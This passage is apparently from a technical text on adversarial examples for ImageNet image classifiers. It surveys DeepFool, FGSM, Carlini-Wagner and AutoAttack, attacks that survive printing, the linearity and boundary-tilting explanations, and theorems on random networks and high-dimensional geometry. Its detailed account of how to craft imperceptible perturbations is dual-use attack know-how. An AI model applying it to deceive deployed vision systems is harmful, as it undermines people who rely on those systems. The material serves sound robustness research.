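On the ImageNet validation photographs, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.27% of the photograph's norm for CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The DeepFool paper describes this as a thousandth of the image, but the averages are nearer to 1/370 and 1/530. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needed 3.5% and 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the paper used a single ε for FGSM on all photographs, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured the perturbations in the L2 norm, for which FGSM was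 not designed.

Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had solved with L-BFGS and changed the part that represents the wrong label. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

where z are the logits and t is the target class. If the leading logit for a photograph is 7 higher than that of "barbershop", f is 7. It falls to zero when "barbershop" draws level. With κ = 0 the attack then has nothing more to gain from the second term and works only on making the perturbation smaller. A larger κ makes it continue until "barbershop" leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake.

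Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the loss f on small datasets, and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, gave the largest perturbations. They attributed this to its uneven gradient, which in their tests was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore much too large near the end, when the search should be reducing the perturbation. Logits change more evenly, so one value of c works throughout.

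The attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and searches over u, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. It tries 20 values of c, narrowing in on the smallest that works, with up to 10,000 steps for each. It then rounds the result to whole grey levels and repairs any damage from the rounding, so the altered picture, unlike the printed panda, still fools the network after being saved as a file. The whole process took no more than a few minutes per image.

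No single attack is strongest on every network, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which Durgule describes as a parameter-free ensemble of complementary attacks. Its standard version combines two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest boundary, and a black-box attack that changes random square patches without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The user chooses the norm and the budget but not the step sizes, so they can't accidentally weaken the test by choosing bad ones. Researchers need AutoAttack mainly for defended networks, since a well-run iterated attack usually defeats an undefended one.

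### Near misses and distant classes

An untargeted attack can succeed just by changing the label from one terrier to another, and the one-step results of Dong and colleagues suggest that many successes were narrow. After the attack, VGG16 ranked the correct label first on only 8.6% of images but in its top five on 36.9%, so the correct label was still in second to fifth place on more than a quarter of the images. For ResNet18, the top-5 figure was 31.8%. These figures don't identify the label that ranked first, but they show that a network with top-1 accuracy near zero can still retain some information about the object.

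Carlini and Wagner's targeted and untargeted attacks on Inception v3 both succeeded on all 1,000 photographs, but they differed in how large a perturbation they needed. Each column below comes from a separate attack that minimises the quantity shown in that column. The last column counts how many of the 89,401 pixels changed at all.

| Goal of the attack | L2 norm | Largest change, in grey levels | Pixels changed |
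|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.32 | 1.0 | 48 |
| A random wrong class | 0.96 | 1.5 | 410 |
| The least likely class | 2.22 | 2.6 | 5,200 |

Changing the prediction to the least likely class takes a perturbation with about seven times the L2 norm needed to change it to just any wrong class. Random targets fall in between. Some of them are easy to reach because, for a photograph of a dog, about 12% of the wrong classes are other dog breeds.

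Even the hardest goal needs only a very small change. An L2 norm of 0.32 is equivalent to moving about 6,700 of the picture's 268,203 values by one grey level and leaving the rest alone. Carlini and Wagner write that they can produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes it by one level. Their averages support this when any wrong class will do. For a chosen class, the average is above one level, so the claim can hold only for some of the photographs, though changes of two or three levels would be just as invisible.

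The difference between strong and weak attacks is also clearer when the target class is distant. When Carlini and Wagner tuned the size of a single gradient-sign step, it always produced some wrong class, but it reached a random target on only 2% of photographs and the least likely class on none. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found the same on 18 ImageNet networks. One step reached a random target less than 3% of the time, and larger steps did worse. Ten small steps gave a high success rate on every network.

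### Random noise of the same size

These perturbations work because of their direction. In the four-pixel example, there are 16 ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1. Only two of them change the answer, and a third produces an exact tie. In an image with 150,528 values, the effects of random changes cancel almost completely. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise often lowers the loss.

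*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that, for linear classifiers, the ratio between the sizes of random noise and adversarial perturbation needed for the same effect grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, d. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the image. The shortest path to the boundary runs in one particular direction. A random step of length 1 in d dimensions typically covers only about 1/√d in that direction, because its length is spread over all the others. To reach the boundary, the random step must therefore be about √d times as long, and √d is about 400 for an ImageNet photograph.

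They also tested a more general form of this claim, in which the attacker may use only perturbations from a randomly chosen subspace with m dimensions. The shortest perturbation in that subspace that fools the network should be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. When m is a hundredth of d, the formula predicts a factor of 10, and the average over 1,000 images was 10.4 for both ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For noise in a single random direction, where the factor of 400 applies, they show only one photograph. VGG-F mistook a cauliflower for an artichoke under both adversarial and random perturbations, but only the random one was visible. The figure of 400 is therefore an extrapolation on ImageNet, though the formula behind it held closely wherever they measured it.

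In DeepFool, a perturbation of 0.27% of the photograph's norm is enough to change CaffeNet's answer. Random noise would need a norm about as large as the photograph's own to do the same, and noise that strong would obscure the picture. A network can therefore classify grainy photographs well and still be easy to attack, so tests with random noise reveal almost nothing about its vulnerability to adversarial examples.

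Because of the square root, an attacker who controls only a random hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long, which for CaffeNet is still under 3% of the photograph's norm. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this by building a perturbation entirely out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at many sizes and positions. The text was invisible when added to a photograph, but the network classified the result as a pineapple.

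### Printed and photographed images

All of these attacks give the network exact pixel values. Printing and photographing an image alters those values, but changes of a few grey levels can still fool the network. In 2016, researchers photographed printed adversarial images with a mobile phone and gave the photographs to an Inception network trained on ImageNet, which misclassified a large fraction of them.

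The result for random noise makes it less surprising that some adversarial examples survive being printed and photographed. This process can change a picture far more than the attack did, but if its changes aren't directed at the decision boundary, they won't necessarily undo a perturbation chosen to cross it. Even so, many adversarial examples will no longer fool the classifier, particularly those with the smallest perturbations, which only just cross the boundary.

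An attacker can also adapt the changes to survive printing and photographing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with six images and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The researchers printed the images, took 113 photographs with an iPhone and cropped them automatically using printed markers. They compared ordinary FGSM and PGD with versions that compute the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed printout. The modified attacks did consistently better and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero. The same images worked poorly when given to the network directly as files, because the attack had fitted them to the printer and camera. Printing caused most of the difficulty. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that printing and photographing an image doesn't reliably protect the network, at least against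 someone who can test the attack on similar equipment.

### Whether more accurate networks are easier to fool

ImageNet networks quickly became more accurate after AlexNet, but they did not necessarily become harder to fool. In DeepFool's tests, GoogLeNet had a lower top-1 error than CaffeNet (31.3% against 42.6%) but could be fooled with a smaller perturbation.

Su and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with 18 networks ranging from AlexNet to NASNet, a 2017 design found by automatic search. The networks' top-1 accuracies ran from 41.5% to 82.7%. They attacked each network on the same 1,000 validation images, excluding any it already misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation that worked. They used iterated gradient-sign steps for the L-infinity norm and Carlini and Wagner's attack for the L2 norm. In both norms, the necessary perturbation shrank roughly in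 line with the logarithm of the error rate, so each halving of the error reduced it by about the same amount. They concluded that the designers of these networks had sacrificed robustness for accuracy.

Part of the L2 result may come from how Su and colleagues measured it. They divided each L2 norm by the number of pixels because the networks take inputs of different sizes. But when every value changes by the same amount, the L2 norm grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Their division therefore makes networks with larger inputs look more fragile, and the more accurate networks tend to have larger inputs. The L-infinity results show the same trend without this problem, so the trend is probably real.

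However, more accurate networks are not always easier to fool. One of the most vulnerable networks in the study was a small MobileNet with an accuracy of only 59.1%. A network's family mattered more than its size, and within three of the families the deeper versions were slightly harder to fool in the L-infinity norm. When Kurakin and colleagues added two blocks of layers to Inception v3, its clean accuracy rose from 78.4% to 78.7%, and its accuracy under the one-step attack at 2/255 rose from 30.8% to 33.5%. VGG16 was the most accurate of the three networks that Dong and colleagues attacked, and it also kept the largest share of its correct answers under attack.

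These exceptions suggest that accuracy itself did not cause the weakness. More likely, the designs that raised accuracy between 2012 and 2017 also happened to be vulnerable to smaller perturbations, and nobody was selecting for resistance. The differences between the networks are also small compared with what they have in common. Carlini and Wagner's attack made almost all of the 18 networks output the attacker's chosen label almost every time.

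## The view that networks are too close to linear

A change of about one grey level per pixel value is enough to make Inception v3 give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail in this way because they are too close to linear, and an image has so many pixels that a linear function can add up tiny changes into a large one. The first guess had been that the networks fail because they are extremely nonlinear.

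### Adding up many small changes

The argument starts with a single score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. Adding a perturbation η gives

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The gradient-sign step then raises the score most, because every value contributes ε times the size of its weight. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by

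ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

In the four-pixel example this was 0.1 × 2.5 × 4 = 1. A photograph at ImageNet's usual size has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value moves by one grey level, the shift is

1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

The average pixel value contributes only 0.00004 to this shift. If the score is one class's lead over another, the shift nearly cancels the lead of 7 that gave the Sealyham terrier 52% confidence in the earlier example, and a change of 1.2 grey levels would cancel that lead completely.

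If each value moves up or down at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so with weights of equal size the score shifts by about

1/255 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change is 388 times as effective, although both perturbations move every value by exactly one grey level.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds only to the pattern that matches its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns.

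By the same arithmetic, training on noisy images should give little protection, since random noise barely changes the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST digits, randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Why deep networks behave almost linearly

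A deep network consists largely of weighted sums, although its output is not simply a weighted sum of the pixels. Between these sums, most networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As long as a change to the image switches none of these units on or off, the logits are exactly a linear function of the pixels. A larger change switches some units, and the slope changes a little each time.

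Designers chose nearly linear units because they make training easier. The older sigmoid unit follows an S-shaped curve. At its flat ends the gradient is close to zero and training makes little progress, so designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a conflict between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool, since units that give useful gradients for adjusting weights also give an attacker useful gradients for adjusting pixels.

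For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear. Its confidence in a class is high only near a learned point in pixel space and falls with distance in every direction. Under the one-step attack on MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The maxout network's average confidence on its mistakes was 97.6%. This supports the linear account of why networks assign such high confidence to wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that linearity causes the mistakes, because the RBF network still got more than half of the digits wrong. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried had high error even on their training data.

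### How far the near-linear region extends

If a score is exactly linear, the misclassified images fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, rather than small pockets scattered around each image. Any perturbation that lowers the score by more than the correct class's lead will fool the network, whatever else it does to the picture.

The experiment with the handwritten 4 is also consistent with this view. As Goodfellow and colleagues changed the image along the gradient-sign direction, the ten logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network gave the right answer only in a narrow band around the original. Wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches outside that band, and the predictions became more extreme farther out.

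That result came from one digit and one MNIST network, but the earlier ImageNet measurements also suggest that networks are nearly linear over short distances. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds, where an exactly linear classifier would need one. Fawzi and colleagues also derived a formula for nearly flat boundaries that closely matched their measurements.

The linear approximation fails for larger perturbations. If a step causes a linear classifier to misclassify an image, a longer step in the same direction can never restore the right answer. Yet Inception v3 was slightly more accurate after a single step of 16 grey levels than after one of 4. It therefore seems to be close to linear over the grey level or so that an untargeted attack needs, but it is clearly nonlinear by 16 levels.

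### A linear classifier on ImageNet

In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2015) used a linear classifier instead of a deep network. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained the classifier to compute each logit directly as a weighted sum of the 12,288 pixel values. It has about 12.3 million weights, and training took a few tens of minutes on one graphics card. Its top-1 accuracy was about 3%, which is poor but thirty times better than guessing.

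The gradient of a class's logit with respect to the image is that class's weights, so fooling this classifier requires no backward pass. Karpathy made it label a photograph "goldfish" by adding a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image.

The change was easier to see when the classifier was trained with stronger regularisation, which here means a penalty on large weights. A strong penalty produced smooth weights and an accuracy of only 1.6%, and the altered photographs looked noticeably different from the originals. The most accurate classifier, at 3.0%, had noisier weights and was easier to fool. With a very weak penalty, the accuracy was 2.8%, and the classifier assigned the wrong class with 100% confidence to altered photographs that were practically indistinguishable from the originals. A simple explanation is that smaller weights mean a smaller m in the formula ε × m × n,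 so the attacker needs a larger ε for the same shift.

Karpathy's linear classifier is wrong on 97% of photographs, which makes it a poor substitute for AlexNet, and he showed examples without counting how often the attack worked. Still, his pictures are good evidence that an invisible change can fool an ImageNet classifier that has neither depth nor convolution. Depth may even help a classifier resist such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that stays constant around every training image, which a linear classifier cannot do. However, ordinary training does not encourage it to learn such a function.

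### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the dot-product argument leaves out the size of the original score, w · x. The shift grows with the number of pixels, but w · x is also a sum over all the pixels. If both grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. They then trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. At either size, fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1.

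Whether the objection carries over to photographs depends on how the products of weights and pixel values add up. With n = 150,528, pixel values of about 0.5 and weights of about 0.01, products with random signs mostly cancel and give a score of about 2, which a shift of 5.9 overwhelms. If the products all have the same sign, the score is about 750 and the shift hardly matters. Enlarging a digit repeats each product many times with the same sign, so the score grows as fast as the shift. The extra pixels of a detailed photograph don't necessarily add up this way, so the experiment shows that high dimension alone is not enough to make a network easy to fool, but it may still contribute.

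Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier had weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To change the classifier's answer by following the gradient, an attacker has to lighten a black right half past middle grey, and a person would agree that the picture had moved towards the other class.

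Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers look different from those that fool deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled a linear classifier on 3s and 7s from MNIST, and thought the perturbation they used had no recognisable connection with the digits. Tanay and Griffin showed that it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. It is also easy to see, whereas the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet resembles fine static and can't be seen once added to the image. Tanay and Griffin therefore think that linear classifiers on MNIST and deep networks on ImageNet have different problems.

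### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin begin their own explanation with the fact that real images fill only a thin part of pixel space and hardly vary in many directions. A boundary has to separate the classes where the images are, but its angle in those directions makes almost no difference to accuracy.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose the average image of one class is at (−1, 0), that of the other is at (1, 0), and images vary very little in the second coordinate. A vertical boundary through the origin is at distance 1 from both averages. If the boundary tilts by an angle δ, the distance falls to cos δ. At 84 degrees the distance is only about 0.1, yet the boundary still classifies nearly every image as before. An attacker can then push an image across the boundary with a small step, mostly along the second coordinate, where real images barely vary.

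Tanay and Griffin calculated an example in which the images have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image.

They attributed strong tilting to overfitting, in which a classifier fits peculiarities of its training images that don't recur in new ones. To test this, they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with noise, so that a classifier could label every training image correctly only by overfitting. With regularisation, the boundary tilted by about 3 degrees from the one halfway between the class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and the boundary tilted by about 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled this classifier were barely visible and looked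 like static, much like GoogLeNet's, even though the classifier was linear. On the real 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to about 83 with the weakest.

Karpathy's results fit this account quite well, since his most weakly regularised classifier was the easiest to fool with changes too small to see. They also suggest that some tilt improves accuracy on ImageNet, because his smoothest classifier was only about half as accurate as his best. Tanay and Griffin allow for this by distinguishing tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that only overfits.

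They lacked evidence that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks. Their remedy, regularisation, also failed when they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, a common step before training. A regularised classifier then reached a test error of 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. They concluded that regularisation helps only when it acts on the pixels directly, and that nobody yet knew how to regularise a deep network effectively.

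Tilting is compatible with much of the linear view. Both accounts allow a flat boundary, and in both, an attacker succeeds by combining many small changes. Tanay and Griffin add a condition on the weights, which explains why some linear classifiers are fragile and others are not.

### When one step fails

Replacing one gradient-sign step with many small ones within the same perturbation budget makes the attack on Inception v3 much stronger, which would not happen if the network were linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects more generally that some adversarial examples violate the classifier's local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

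Networks trained to resist the one-step attack are the clearest evidence that linearity is not the whole cause. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) note in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that such networks remain vulnerable to attacks with several steps, and that explaining this theoretically is still a challenge. If linearity were the whole cause, resistance to the one-step attack should have made these networks safe.

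These networks have had special training, but a single step of the right length usually fools an undefended one. This supports the linear view for attacks that only need to reach the nearest wrong class. A single step almost never reaches a chosen distant class, though ten small steps usually do. Near-linearity therefore better explains why attacks on ordinary networks need so little computation than why an attacker can obtain almost any label.

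### Theorems about random networks

Proving anything about a trained ImageNet network is very hard, because nobody has a simple description of its weights. But before training, the weights are random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve. Since 2020, mathematicians have proved that many of these untrained networks have adversarial examples.

A linear classifier can choose between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w · x. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, |w · x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, as in DeepFool's formula, so it is typically about ‖x‖/√d, which is a small fraction of ‖x‖ when d is large. In a nonlinear network, the gradient of f takes the place of w. If the gradient stays large and nearly constant over that short distance, a step along it will change the sign of f.

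Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x, following the gradient in tiny steps almost certainly changes the network's answer within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

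Later theorems relaxed the conditions. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough to fool two-layer networks of a wide range of widths, and presented this as theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed depth, provided that the layers do not differ enormously in width. It also showed that some very deep random networks compute an almost constant function, so no nearby input gets a different answer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the restriction on width. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image.

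All of these theorems concern fully connected networks, while AlexNet and most of its successors are convolutional. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width also have adversarial examples. His proof uses the geometry of high-dimensional space instead of near-linearity, and gives no method for finding the examples.

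Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, for a fixed input x with d values between −1 and 1, one gradient step changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. The length of the step stays below a constant however large d is. When most of the input values are not close to zero, this length is again of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible because even a random linear function requires it. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, only two classes, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, though they expect similar ideas to work for ReLU.

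### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems show that a network can be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input before it has seen any data. This sensitivity therefore doesn't require overfitting or peculiarities of ImageNet, and training would have to remove it. Changing an untrained network's answer does not turn a right answer into a wrong one, however, because the network has learned nothing. Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem applies to any distribution of inputs, including ones for which a robust classifier exists.

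But training could remove this fragility, at least in principle, by aligning the weights with the images as in the black-and-white problem. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. Montanari and Wu mention a theorem that trained two-layer ReLU networks are fragile if they classify all their training data correctly and the number of training examples is at most √d. For inputs of ImageNet's size, that limit is 388 images, far below the 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set.

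Experiments give some reason to think the sensitivity persists after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the digits scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

The predicted distances also roughly match those measured on ImageNet. For 150,528 values, ‖x‖/√d is 0.26% of the photograph's norm, and DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.27% for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The closeness is partly luck, because the theorems leave constant factors unspecified and cover two classes instead of a thousand. Still, it suggests that the products of gradient and pixel values in these trained networks cancel almost as thoroughly as they would with random weights. A strongly tilted boundary would produce equally short distances,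 so the measurements do not establish whether training failed to remove the initial sensitivity or created a new one.

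## The view that high-dimensional space puts errors near every image

The theorems about random networks rely on assumptions about how a network computes its answer. In 2018 several groups of researchers tried to do without such assumptions. They argued that in a space with very many dimensions, even a small set of points lies close to almost every other point. If so, a network that misclassifies only a few images would have errors near almost every image, whatever its design and training.

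### The argument on a sphere

The simplest version uses the unit sphere in n dimensions, the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 150,528, the number of values in an ImageNet photograph, that is about 0.0026.

Suppose a class fills the half of the sphere where the first coordinate is positive. A typical point in the other half has a first coordinate of about −0.0026, so a step of roughly that length takes it into the class. To lie more than 0.01 away, a point needs a first coordinate below −0.01, almost four times the typical size, and very few points have one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this bound:

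share of the sphere farther than ε from the class ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For ε = 0.01, the exponential is exp(−7.5), or about 0.05%, and the constant in front lowers this to 0.03%. The exact share is even smaller, about 0.005%. Nearly every point is therefore within 0.01 of the class, which is a very short step given that two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

A half sphere with a flat edge is the best case for the classifier because, by the isoperimetric inequality, it has the fewest points close to it of any set covering half the sphere. A class region with a folded or scattered shape has more boundary, so even more of the sphere lies near it. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Daniely's proof for random convolutional networks relies on a similar inequality.

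The argument also works for much smaller sets. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins where the first coordinate is 2.33/√n, so a typical point is only about 0.006 away from it. A cap that covers a millionth of the sphere is about 0.012 away. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only roughly doubles the distance to the nearest error.

If a thousand classes shared the sphere equally, each would be about 0.008 from a typical point. Every class of reasonable size is close to almost every point on the sphere, which would explain why an attacker can obtain almost any label. This was hard to explain under the linear view.

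### Errors too rare to observe

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the argument in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network has to decide which sphere the point is on.

They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent from random points on the inner sphere, returning to the surface after every step so that each point the attack reached belonged to the inner class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

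Their theorem connects these two results. If a network classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For an error rate of one in ten million this gives 5.2/22.4 ≈ 0.23. A network can therefore pass a test of millions of points and still have an error close to nearly all of them. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were always close to the theoretical limit.

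Errors are not inevitable on this task, however. One of the three designs, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution, which needs only a modest amount of data. The method links any two points that are closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so it links only the inner points. The theorem thus explains why a few errors are enough to put one near every point, but not why a network makes those errors.

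ImageNet classifiers make enough errors to meet the theorem's first condition. The second condition, that the data cover a sphere evenly, fails even for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues imagined a set of errors all lying at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away from a digit on average. A real convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. So, given the geometry of the digits, a network with about the same error rate could require changes five times as large to fool it.

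### How widely the images have to spread

Other theorems replace the sphere with something closer to photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the images come from a generator that draws d random numbers from a bell curve and turns them smoothly into an image. Moving the random numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least 83% of the images have an adversarial example within a distance of 2L. After rescaling, a typical image has a norm of about √d, so the perturbation is small by comparison when d is large.

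The important quantity is d, the number of independent ways the images vary, not the number of pixels. With L = 1, the perturbation is 20% of the image's norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. To reach the 0.27% that DeepFool needed for CaffeNet, d would have to exceed half a million, which is more than the number of values in the photograph. A smaller L would lower the required d, but nobody knows the right L or d for ImageNet, and the paper's experiments used CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. The theorem also applies to people as classifiers, so if people resist small perturbations, real photographs cannot come from such a generator.

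Shafahi and colleagues instead moved the argument to the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, which contains every possible image. Their theorem depends on U, the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. Suppose the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube. Then the share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an adversarial example is at least

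1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, correcting a misprint in the original. With an even spread and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but the distance between two random images grows with that number and is about 158 at ImageNet's usual size.

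But U can be enormous. Suppose the images of a class never use the top thousandth of any pixel value's range and otherwise spread evenly. Their density is then (1/0.999)^150,528, or about 10⁶⁵. At an L2 distance of 6.1, the most that a 4/255 budget allows, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. This class would still be easy to attack, because a cube with sides of 0.999 has practically the same geometry as the full cube, but the formula is too weak to prove it.

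The main objection to all of these theorems is that real photographs are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as "a warning about geometry" and not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging MNIST digits did not make a linear classifier easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues later enlarged the digits by copying each pixel into a square block. They proved that this does not make the best possible classifier easier to fool either, because doubling the digits' width doubles both their L2 norm and the perturbation the classifier can withstand. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training.

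They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to photographs varying in more ways than digits and so spreading more widely through the cube. If that is right, ImageNet's variety may matter more than its resolution.

### Errors in noise

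Researchers can avoid this objection by choosing the distribution themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made noisy copies of a single photograph by adding Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The distribution of these copies is known exactly, unlike that of photographs.

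If the boundary near the photograph is flat, the share μ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong determines the distance to the nearest error:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise typically has a norm of σ√n, which is about 39 for an ImageNet photograph. The nearest error should therefore be about 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is.

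To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image had an error rate of 1%, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. On most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

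An untargeted attack on the same panda reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. The formula would fit that distance only if the network labelled about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". The formula may therefore work better for some classes than others, even on one photograph.

Ford and colleagues also proved, without assuming a flat boundary, that for any network with an error rate of μ on the noisy copies, at least half of those copies have an error within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). Unlike the sphere and cube theorems, this result applies to real ImageNet photographs with noise added. But it covers only the noisy copies, which are visibly grainy at σ = 0.1, where the noise averages about 25 grey levels. For the clean photograph, the link between the error rate on noisy copies and the distance to the nearest error still depends on the boundary being nearly flat, as in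 the linear view. That link fails for an MNIST network with adversarial training, which resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better on noisy digits.

Removing the errors near an image probably requires removing almost all errors on images with heavy noise, which is difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. On ImageNet, training with noise raised Inception v3's accuracy on noisy photographs from 40.3% to only 67.5%, averaged over five noise levels.

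### Raising the resolution of the same pictures

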